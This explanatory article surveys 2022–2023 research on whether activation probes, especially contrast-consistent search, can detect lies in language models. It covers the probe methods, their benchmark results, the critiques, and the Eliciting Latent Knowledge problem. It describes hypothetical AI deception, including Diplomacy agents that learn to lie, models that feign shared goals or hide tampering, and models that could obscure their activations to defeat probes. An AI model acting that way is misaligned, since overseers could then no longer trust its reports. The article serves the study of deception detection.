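# Claims from 2022–2023 that activation probes could serve as AI lie detectors

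## What is an activation probe, and why might one detect lies?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The property can be anything a researcher can label, such as a sentence's sentiment or truth. Between December 2022 and December 2023, several research groups reported that probes on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could separate true statements from false ones. Some suggested that such a probe might reveal when a model lies. Researchers are still testing the idea. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, and concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

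### From text to activations

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a 2023 paper by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, explains how a language model processes the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model first splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (60 in LLaMA 30b, the Meta model that Levinstein and Herrmann tested). Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. For this phrase, "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, should get a high probability.

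The vectors inside the stack are called activations, or hidden states. In models of this size, each vector holds several thousand numbers, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should represent.

Each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In the sentence "The earth is round", the vector at "The" is the same whatever follows, and any judgement the model computes about the whole sentence can appear only at the end. Truth probes therefore usually read the last token. Researchers choose the layer more by trial and error. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, reasoning that a model probably processes grammar and word meaning first, while Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, sometimes got their best results from middle layers.

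### Training a probe

Researchers usually start with statements labelled true or false, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They run each statement through the model and save one layer's activation vector at the last token. The probe receives only this vector, not the text, and returns a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the statement is true. Training repeatedly adjusts the probe's settings to shrink the gap between its outputs and the labels, while the language model stays unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject, because a probe trained only on statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities.

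A probe trained on labeled examples is supervised. Unsupervised probes are trained without labels, and the best known comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method developed by Burns and colleagues.

A linear probe has the simplest useful form:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since there is one weight for each activation, the weights define a direction in activation space, and the weighted sum measures how far the activation vector lies along that direction.

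Suppose a model has only two numbers per vector, and training has produced w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0. The activations below are invented.

| Statement | Activations | Weighted sum | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandium has the atomic number of 21 (true) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Tripoli is a city in Libya (true) | (3, 5) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Rome is the name of a country (false) | (2, 5) | −1 | 0.27 |
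| Alan Turing invented the power loom (false) | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |

Neither number separates the truths from the falsehoods by itself. The first number, for example, is 1 and 3 for the truths and 2 and 0 for the falsehoods, so no cut-off divides them. The weighted sum does. On a graph, the two truths lie on one side of the line a₂ = 2a₁ and the two falsehoods on the other. The direction (2, −1), perpendicular to that line, is the truth direction of this tiny model. With thousands of dimensions, it is easy to find a direction that separates a small training set by chance, so a probe should be judged on unfamiliar statements.

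A linear probe can do very little computing of its own. Levinstein and Herrmann note that if it works, the information was probably easy to extract. A bigger probe, itself a small neural network, may score higher but leave more doubt about whether the model or the probe computed the information.

### Falsehoods, errors and lies

A falsehood is an untrue statement, and identifying one requires only checking the statement against the facts. A lie also depends on the speaker, because it is a statement that the model asserts but internally represents as false. An error is a falsehood that the model represents as true.

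A model's false output alone rarely shows whether the model represents the statement as false. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, quotes GPT-3, an early language model, answering that a person who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck. The model may have represented the superstition as true, or it may have represented it as false and given the familiar answer anyway. Cooney and colleagues add another possibility, using the example of a model that developers have trained to claim the sky is green. The model lies only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It might instead have come to represent the sky as green, or it might have learned the response as a conditioned reflex, without representing the sentence as false.

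Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | Model represents it as true | Model represents it as false |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserted statement is true** | Honest and correct | A lie that happens to be true |
| **Asserted statement is false** | An error | An ordinary lie |

A lie detector has to separate the columns of this table, whereas a classifier of true and false statements separates the rows. On simple facts, a capable model mostly represents truths as true and falsehoods as false, so two of the four boxes are nearly empty and both kinds of classifier get the same score. A researcher therefore cannot tell from high accuracy on capital cities and chemical elements which kind they have built.

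Researchers define "lie" differently. Evans and colleagues deliberately left belief out of their definition, in which an AI lie is a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Cooney and colleagues require belief but not intent to deceive, though they note that everyday usage usually requires both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind, sets a narrower target, "strategic deception", in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. This excludes hallucinations and known falsehoods without deceptive intent. Usage was looser still in 2023, when Levinstein and Herrmann wrote that the habit of generating confident falsehoods is "sometimes called lying and sometimes called hallucinating".

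### The two parts of a lie detector

If a lie is a mismatch between what a model asserts and what it represents as true, a lie detector must read what the model represents as true and compare it with what the model asserts. Evans and colleagues described such a detector in 2021 and noted that a sincerely deluded system could produce many falsehoods without triggering it.

Suppose a model instructed to mislead tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The detector reads the model's activations on that sentence, and the probe returns 0.04. The model has asserted something that its activations mark as false, so the detector flags it. Now suppose a second model gives the same answer because it learned the wrong capital. The probe returns 0.9, and the detector correctly does not flag the answer as a lie.

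A probe that only sorts true statements from false ones can show at most what a model believes, which is not enough to detect a lie. In the standard experiment, researchers write the statements and the model merely processes them. The model asserts nothing, so the data contain no lies. Even inferring what the model "believes" requires further argument, because a supervised probe learns to match labels that record whether each statement is true. Philosophers also dispute whether models have beliefs at all.

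Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving anybody. They also give evidence that a prompt can sometimes change what a model represents, in which case the output and the representation may agree. One practical response to these problems is to set a baseline. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance it consistently takes as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper samples five answers to each question under those conditions and discards the questions that the assistant gets wrong. Any later answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie. This makes the labels workable, but the evidence for the belief comes from the model's behaviour in another conversation.

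Researchers can also skip the explicit comparison and train a probe directly on examples of honest and lying answers. To label those examples, someone must still decide which answers are lies. This requires attributing beliefs and purposes to the model, which Smith and colleagues consider "in the best case difficult and in the worst case possibly underdetermined".

### Why expect a model to represent truth?

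A language model might represent whether statements are true because doing so would help it predict the next token, even though truth is not part of its training objective. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Burns and colleagues called truth "a useful feature for many tasks". They reasoned that a run of wrong answers suggests that more will follow, and that a model can use this pattern only if it somehow represents the earlier answers as wrong. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar example from video, in which a system that predicts the next frame may infer the positions and velocities of objects because the next frame depends on them.

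The argument is plausible, but it only gives a model a reason to represent something close to truth. It doesn't establish what that something is. People write many falsehoods, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, notes that the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one. This is a good reason to look beyond a model's output to its activations. But the activations also need cautious interpretation, because "what people would write here" may predict text better than "what is true", and the two coincide on uncontroversial facts.

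### What researchers wanted in 2021

Two reports from late 2021 explain why someone might want such a reading. In *Truthful AI*, published that October, Evans and colleagues worried that AI systems could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. They proposed standards, backed by institutions that would evaluate systems before and after release. They distinguished truthfulness, which means stating only what is true, from honesty, which means stating only what the system believes. They preferred to regulate truthfulness because it requires no theory of machine belief, and because a developer could pass honesty checks by building a system that sincerely believes convenient falsehoods.

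Evans and colleagues give the lie detector a minor part in their plan. It is one of three examples of transparency, next to a comparison with brain scans, and they say only that building one "might be possible" for some AI systems. They thought it could help developers find situations that induce dishonesty, but they did not claim that anyone had such a tool.

The second report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), came in December from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Its subject is how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The running example is the SmartVault, an automated building that guards a diamond. An AI searches through possible sequences of actions, a predictor forecasts what the security camera would show after each one, and people pick the forecasts that look good. Some sequence might swap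 the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast footage would look perfect. Yet to forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some form have taken the tampering into account, so it has latent knowledge of the tampering.

An obvious remedy is to attach a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it generalises to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers on the training cases, so the translator cannot score higher, and the simulator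 scores higher wherever the human labellers make mistakes. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when developers need the translator's answer.

The report requires a method that works in the worst case. A proposal is rejected if it fails in even one plausible scenario, however well it might work on current systems, because the authors feared that techniques suited to human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards and leave no time to develop replacements. They did not formally define knowledge and considered only cases where the model clearly "knew" something. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

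Probes fit this programme, but Christiano and colleagues stated a reservation. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, they wrote, one could simply look at it, after ruling out that it represented "human thinks there is a diamond" instead. The hard cases are those in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. A linear probe assumes the easy case, in which truth can be read from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Christiano and colleagues also considered checking whether a reporter's answers were consistent with one another, the general idea that CCS turned into a working method a year later. They doubted that consistency would be enough: "We suspect that there is always some cheating strategy."

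The main works that took up the question, or tested the answers:

- December 2022: Burns and colleagues search for a truth direction without labels.
- April 2023: Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, train supervised probes on true and false statements.
- June 2023: Li and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shift activations to make a model's answers more truthful.
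- June 2023: Levinstein and Herrmann test the methods of Burns and of Azaria and Mitchell on negated sentences.
- October 2023: Zou and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering*, read and steer honesty in chat models.
- October 2023: Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, study whether truth has a linear direction.
- December 2023: *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS consistency conditions.
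- February 2025: Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, train probes to catch deceptive answers.
- November 2025: Smith and colleagues question whether the available test cases contain real deception.
- June 2026: Cooney and colleagues test detectors on models trained to lie.
- September 2026: *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests probes on models playing a role.

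## What did contrast-consistent search show, and what did its authors say about lying?

Supervised probes are trained on statements that someone has already labeled true or false, which is possible for capital cities but not for questions nobody can answer. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither labels nor the model's own answers. They avoided the model's answers because, they argued, a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained on human ratings may make mistakes that the raters cannot detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It looks for a direction in the model's activations that is consistent with this rule.

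### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS starts from questions with two possible answers, such as whether the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. The researchers made two texts from each question, one ending in each answer (here, "positive" and "negative"). Exactly one of the two texts is correct, but the method doesn't require knowing which. They ran both texts through the model and saved the activations at the last token, which gave a pair of vectors for each question.

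The two vectors differ partly because one answer is right and the other wrong, and partly because the texts end in different words. The difference in wording is useless, but a probe could obey the rule by relying on it alone. It could give every "positive" text a probability of 1 and every "negative" text a probability of 0, and each pair would add up to one. Burns and colleagues therefore normalised the vectors before training. They subtracted the average vector of the "positive" texts from each "positive" vector, then did the same separately for the "negative" texts. They also rescaled the vectors, which they considered less essential.

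Suppose one activation is 5 in every text that ends in "positive" and 1 in every text that ends in "negative". Subtracting each group's average leaves 0 everywhere, so the probe cannot use this activation. Suppose another activation is 1 in correct texts and −1 in incorrect ones. If half the reviews are favourable, half the texts in each group are correct, so both averages are 0 and the subtraction changes nothing.

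This outcome depends on the even split. If nine reviews in ten were favourable, the "positive" texts would average 0.8, and subtracting that average would leave an activation of 0.2 in the correct ones and −1.8 in the incorrect ones. The sign would still be right, but the variance would drop from 1 to 0.36. With only favourable reviews it would drop to zero, and the subtraction would erase truth along with wording. *Ground truth label imbalance impairs the performance of contrast-consistent search*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reports that every training set in the paper had balanced answers and that CCS can fail without this balance. It is hard to see how anyone would balance a set of questions that nobody can answer.

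Subtracting an average also leaves irregular differences in place. If an activation marked the last word of the text but had the wrong sign one time in ten, its sign after the subtraction would still identify the word nine times in ten. An early commentary, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, raised this possibility. Burns replied by email that the method seemed to work in practice and didn't seem to find such features, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* later documented cases in which it found something other than knowledge.

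### Two losses in place of labels

The probe itself is linear, like the one in the earlier example, and takes the normalised vector as its input. Since there are no labels to match, training adjusts the weights and the constant to shrink the sum of two losses. If the probe's outputs for the two texts of a pair are p⁺ and p⁻, the losses are:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

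Some values make their roles clearer.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to nearly one, and the smaller is close to zero, so both losses are low. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.9 would mean that both answers are probably right, so the consistency loss is high. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a consistency loss of zero, even though the probe favors neither answer. The confidence loss is included to penalize this solution.

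CCS calculates the probability of the first answer by averaging two estimates, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻). If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the result is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so CCS picks the first answer. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, so choosing a run needed no labels either.

The last row of the table comes from Fabien Roger's replication, *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*. A probe that returns the same number for every input gets its lowest total loss, 0.20, when that number is 0.4. Roger found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on questions outside the training set. These probes often rated both answers as true or both as false. They still picked the right answer most of the time, because they tended to be more confident when they were right. Their answers can therefore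 be useful, but their outputs are not the coherent probabilities that the losses were meant to produce. The original paper's picture of neatly separated probabilities shows training data.

### Which side is true?

The first two rows of the table give opposite answers but have the same loss, so a probe that gets every question right scores the same as one that gets every question wrong. CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true.

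In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggested a way to tell which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Scandium has the atomic number 21" and "Rome is the name of a country" in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "Scandium has the atomic number 21 and Rome is the name of a country" must be false. Whichever group the probe assigns it to is the false group. This works only if the model can also evaluate combined statements. Burns and colleagues did not carry out the test, but *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used the same kind of logic to make the method fully unsupervised.

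For their own results, Burns and colleagues scored the predictions on each test set under both labellings and reported the higher accuracy, "for simplicity". A probe that was right 30% of the time under one labelling would therefore count as 70% accurate, and no probe could score below 50%.

Taking the better labelling would barely help a probe that guessed by tossing coins. On a test set of 400 questions, it would raise the expected score from 50% to about 52%. It can help a random direction in activation space more, because that direction may happen to line up with something that separates most of the good answers from the bad ones, in either orientation. Roger scored probes that had received no training and found that their accuracy was "very high". Training improved on them, though not by a huge margin. Random probes are a fairer comparison than coin tosses, but the original paper did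 not include them.

The missing label would be a minor problem in practice, since a few questions with known answers would usually supply it. A lie detector still needs it, because with the labels reversed the detector would flag honest answers and pass lies.

### Six models and ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models of three kinds. RoBERTa and DeBERTa process a whole text at once and were trained to fill in hidden words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the answer. GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it predicts text from left to right, as ChatGPT does.

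The ten datasets covered the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news articles and encyclopedia entries, yes-no questions, physical common sense, causes and effects, story endings, and whether one text implies or answers another. For each, the researchers took 1,000 examples (500 in one case), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They repeated this with about nine phrasings of the question per dataset.

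The researchers compared CCS with two main alternatives. The first was calibrated zero-shot prompting, which compared the probabilities the model itself gave to the two answers, after shifting the cut-off so that its predictions split evenly between them. The second was logistic regression, a supervised linear probe on the same activations, which served as a ceiling.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
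|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| **Average without T0** | **67.2%** | **71.2%** | **83.7%** |

In the abstract, the researchers describe this as a 4% advantage over zero-shot accuracy "across 6 models", but the average covers five. They reasonably left out T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. With T0 included, the advantage shrinks to 1.2 percentage points. Among the five, T5 accounts for more than half of the advantage, and on RoBERTa the probe did slightly worse than the model's own answers.

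CCS accuracy varied less with the wording of the question than zero-shot accuracy did, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

It was still surprising that the method worked at all, because the researchers had trained the probe without any correct answers and it did about as well as asking the model. But it was a poor detector of anything. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* points out that an error rate of 29% is far too high for questions about safety. The supervised probe was more than 12 points better, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not extract.

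The same commentary objects that the researchers measured accuracy against the correct answers, although the paper's title refers to latent knowledge. A probe that correctly reads a model's false belief is therefore marked wrong. A score of 71% could reflect a mediocre reading of a knowledgeable model or an excellent reading of an ignorant one. The model's ignorance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, since a linear probe trained with labels scored much higher on the same activations. But like any test on plain facts, the score cannot show whether the probe would follow the model's beliefs or the facts where the two differ.

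Of the six models, GPT-J is the closest in design to today's chatbots. CCS scored 61.7% on it, its lowest result, while the supervised probe reached 78.1%. Technical problems may explain part of the low score. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list, records that the released code wrongly added a space and an end-of-text marker to GPT-J's inputs, which matters because CCS reads the last token. Roger found that results on GPT-J depended heavily on the final words of the prompt and that the middle layers were more robust than the last one. The last layer of an autoregressive model mostly serves to predict the next token, so whether the preceding sentence was true may no longer matter there. Bashkansky and colleagues also improved CCS on such models, so 61.7% is not the limit of the approach. But readers of the paper in 2022 had to base any expectations about chatbots on that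 score.

### Does the direction have to do with truth?

A probe can be accurate just because it has learned something specific to one dataset, such as which of two labels is more often correct. To test for this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other one. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, 0.6 points higher than training and testing on the same dataset. They suggested that easy tasks such as judging reviews produce an especially clear difference between right and wrong answers.

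Transfer of this kind is good evidence that a probe isn't relying on dataset-specific tricks. Roger's replication supports this, since a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate ones, at least on tasks the models could solve. The original researchers titled their discussion "CCS finds a task-agnostic representation of truth", but concluded only that models "may have a task-agnostic representation related to what is true".

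They also tested whether CCS was just recovering the model's output. In one test, they took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words, gave it text with no words hidden, and put the proposed answer in the middle of the sentence. The output at the last token should then have little to do with the question. On Amazon reviews, a method based on that output was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for CCS. This is the paper's clearest demonstration that activations can contain information that is not available from the output. But the output in this test was uninformative rather than false, since DeBERTa had not been asked to assert anything.

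Two simpler methods were almost as accurate as CCS, which was right 71.2% of the time. In the first, the researchers subtracted one vector of each question's contrast pair from the other. The two texts are almost identical, so much of the difference should reflect which answer is right. They then found the direction along which these differences varied most, the top principal component, and split the questions into two groups by which side of zero they fell on. This method uses no consistency rule, and it was right 69.2% of the time. A variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters reached 69.8%. CCS sometimes worked when trained on a single contrast pair, although the results then varied a lot between datasets.

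Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature, easy to find inside a model. Scott Emmons argued instead, in a May 2023 post titled *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search (CCS)*, that nearly all of the performance came from the contrast pairs, since standard methods did about as well once they had them. Other researchers had kept telling him that CCS worked because of its loss function.

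Later work on the two losses supports his view. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Meta's autoregressive model Llama-2-7b using one loss at a time. They altered the confidence loss slightly so that it treats both answers symmetrically. On statements about cities, the confidence loss alone gave 98% accuracy and the consistency loss alone gave 70%. In most of their tests, the logical rule that inspired the method contributed rather little.

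Their geometric explanation is that a direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about one without meaning anything. The confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. In a well-made set of contrast pairs, one of these is often the difference between right and wrong answers. When the pairs do not isolate a single difference, the method becomes unreliable. Over 30 random starts, Schouten and Bloem got 99% accuracy on the city statements every time, but on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

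This matters for lie detection because the original argument relied on a special property of truth. If the probe's results depend mostly on whatever differs most within a pair, the researcher who writes the pairs has a large influence on what the probe finds. With film reviews, the difference is fairly clean. A conversation in which a model might be lying contains many other differences, and it is far from obvious how to write two versions that differ only in truth.

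### The misleading prefix

One experiment in the paper comes close to the case of a model that outputs one answer while representing another. Burns and colleagues put a short list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt, in which people in the United States live for 10 years, telescopes work by beams from the eye, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would continue the pattern and give wrong answers too. If its activations still separated right answers from wrong ones, a probe might recover the right answers even when the output was wrong.

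On UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other five models did not show the same pattern.

| Model | Zero-shot, without and with prefix | CCS, without and with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% → 65.6% | 62.1% → 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% → 75.5% | 78.5% → 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% → 59.2% | 61.7% → 61.2% |
| T5 | 58.8% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 73.2% |
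| UnifiedQA | 80.4% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 83.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% → 88.2% | 77.6% → 75.0% |

The prefix lowered the accuracy of the other models' own answers by at most three points, and two models improved. On DeBERTa, it hurt the probe's accuracy more than the model's. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* objected that a method cannot be shown to withstand misleading prompts on models that the prompts fail to mislead. The CCS paper's abstract says that the method maintains high accuracy "even when models are prompted to generate incorrect answers". This is literally correct, since the researchers did prompt all six models that way, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the models gave incorrect answers.

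It is also doubtful that UnifiedQA was imitating falsehood. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues reported that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and concluded that the prefix might be reducing accuracy because it was unlike the text the model was used to. In an appendix, they call the interpretation "ambiguous". They looked for signs of imitation in the words UnifiedQA ranked as most likely after a film review. Without the prefix, the top words were "positive" and "negative", but with it they were unrelated to the review, and many were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. The researchers regarded this as some evidence that the model was copying its context in a meaningful way, but it seems at least as compatible with the prefix having disrupted the model's ability to process the question.

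The researchers got their successful result from the activations of UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input text. They gave it the question together with a proposed answer and left the decoder, which writes the model's answers, idle, so the model was not answering when the activations were recorded. The result still shows that an irrelevant or confusing context does not necessarily destroy information about the right answer. But when they used the decoder's activations instead, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% under the prefix, a drop similar to that of the zero-shot answers.

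As defined earlier, a lie requires an assertion that the model represents as false. In the experiment, one model's answers got worse, for reasons Burns and colleagues could not determine, while the probe was reading something else. This result supports a claim about unreliable outputs rather than lies, and in the body of the paper Burns and colleagues write that the method can work well "even when model outputs are unreliable".

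### From unreliable answers to lies

Burns and colleagues discuss lying mainly as a reason for doing the research. They imagined agents trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for winning, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often profit from breaking them. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect, but they "may still internally represent whether they are lying". Asking them would be useless, but methods like CCS "may still be able to detect whether those models are lying", because the agents' activations might represent their claims as false.

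This describes a full lie detector, one that reads the activations and compares the result with the output. But it is a thought experiment, and the researchers hedged it twice with "may". CCS answers questions with two possible answers, so someone would first have to turn an agent's promise not to attack into such a question, and the researchers gave no procedure for doing that.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" lists as a limitation that its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), had not been tested on "active 'lying' or 'deception'". The authors explained that "we aren't aware of existing evaluation setups for this setting". If somebody built one, they wrote, "a good stress test would be to apply CCS to do 'lie detection'".

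They expected that the method might need changes first, so that it would recover the truth of a statement "rather than what the model says". Without changes, a probe can bring both losses to zero by tracking either one. Suppose an agent intends to attack and consistently denies it. A probe that tracks what the agent is going to say can output 1 for the denial and 0 for the admission, which makes both losses zero. A probe that tracks the truth would output 0 and 1, and both losses would again be zero. Requiring consistency rules out contradictory answers but not consistent lies. The normalisation step does not help, because it removes the average effect of a word, which has no bearing on what the agent means to say.

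CCS has another limitation, which applies even when a model has no intention to mislead. The method can succeed only if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. Burns and colleagues said it was unclear when these conditions hold. When a prompt presents a film review and asks whether it is positive, the model almost has to make a judgement. But an agent writing a message to an ally may be predicting what the ally will do next, without separately assessing whether each sentence is true. A truth probe would then have nothing to detect, however well it worked on questions and answers.

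In the conclusion, the researchers return to the long-term worry. If people reward models for behaviour that looks good, models may acquire an incentive to lie about what they have done, and human evaluators would then be a poor source of truth. Unsupervised methods "circumvent this issue", the researchers wrote, and "may still work even in this scenario". This claim goes further beyond their experiments than anything else they wrote about lying. Working without human labels does avoid training on labels that a deceptive model has corrupted, but they had no data on whether the direction found in such a model would be the model's view of the truth.

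They made more modest claims about their own results, which they called "an initial step toward discovering what language models know". They described unsupervised methods as "both a tractable and underexplored research direction". The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, and its keywords include "honesty" and "truthfulness" but not lying or deception. In a companion post on LessWrong, which places the work in a wider plan for AI safety, Burns said explicitly that the paper does not show that the method can catch actively deceptive models.

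The setups that were missing in 2022 began to appear the next year. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt, so that researchers can compare a model's output with the correct answer it gives in other contexts. Burns kept working on how to learn from models without human labels. In 2025 he co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation* with Wen, Ankner and colleagues. They presented an Anthropic method and used it to train a chat assistant that performed better than a similar one trained on human supervision.

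## How likely did experts think it was that the method would scale?

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on questions that people can already answer, which left open whether it would work on a model that knows more than people do. In his December 2022 companion post to the paper on LessWrong, Burns did not think CCS was likely to find such a model's beliefs as it stood, but he was optimistic about a refined version. In the comments, he gave the post's central hypothesis a probability of about 75–80%, and Paul Christiano gave a closely related one better than even odds. Both hypotheses concern how a future model would represent truth, and nobody in the discussion gave a probability for catching a model in a lie.

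### What Burns assumed and what he disclaimed

The post is about "GPT-n", a future model that learns by predicting text, as GPT-3 did, but knows far more than people. If developers train it on dated news articles and it becomes good at predicting next year's news, it must have learned a great deal about how the world works. Burns wrote that nobody knew how to recover that knowledge "even in principle".

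Burns assumed that GPT-n "does not actively try to obscure its representations". A model that output falsehoods could still meet this condition, as long as it did not rearrange its activations to defeat a probe. Unlike Christiano and colleagues in 2021, Burns chose not to plan for the worst case. He expected to rely on "incidental empirical properties" of neural networks, meaning useful regularities that no theory guarantees.

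According to Burns, the paper did not show:

- that future models will represent truth in a simple way when no human knows the answer
- that existing models have beliefs "in a very meaningful sense"
- that researchers can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say
- that the method can recover superhuman knowledge
- that the method can detect lies by an actively deceptive model, such as a Diplomacy player or an agent that only pretends to share its developers' goals
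- that the method is ready for actual applications

When discussing lying, he repeated the paper's caveats that good tests were missing and that the method might need changes, but his disclaimer is much plainer than the paper's conclusion.

He thought the paper did show that a probe could sort true answers from false ones with surprisingly high accuracy and no labels, which he loosely compared to "unsupervised mind reading". He added that this worked in some cases where the model's output was unreliable, though the evidence from misleading prompts came from one of the six models.

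He also guessed that current models represent only roughly "what a human would say is true". If so, the CCS probes of 2022 were detecting the models' estimate of human opinion. Such a probe would be useful for questions about capital cities, but it would flag a model as lying when it correctly contradicted a common misconception. The guess also weakens Burns's main argument for working without labels, that an unsupervised method has no obvious reason to stop working once a model becomes more capable than its supervisors. Burns acknowledged this himself, calling it a potentially important difference between current and future models.

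### Would a more capable model represent truth at all?

Burns gave three reasons why CCS might fail on GPT-n. The one that troubled him least was its unreliability. CCS still sometimes did no better than chance, but he saw it as a prototype with plenty of room for improvement.

A more serious worry was that GPT-n might know a great deal without assessing whether a given sentence is true. He compared it to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. MuZero's knowledge of the games has no connection to language, so a probe that reads sentences would not find it.

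Burns answered by extending the paper's argument about runs of wrong answers. In his example, a prompt contains very hard questions that GPT-n can answer and people can't, each followed by the correct answer. To continue the pattern, GPT-n would have to represent which answers are true.

The argument's weak point is how often a model would meet text that it could predict better by knowing the truth. People wrote most of its training data, and human opinion is usually enough to predict what people write. One commenter suggested that a model might learn only what "generally accurate authors" would say, including their shared mistakes. Burns agreed that this was likely in many settings, but suspected that truth would improve prediction in enough others. He also saw changing the model as an option, for example with a prompt suggesting that the author might be truthful and superhumanly knowledgeable.

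His central hypothesis is that GPT-n will represent the truth of even superhuman statements much as current models represent features correlated with truth, "or it will be easy to modify GPT-n to make this true".

### Telling the truth-like features apart

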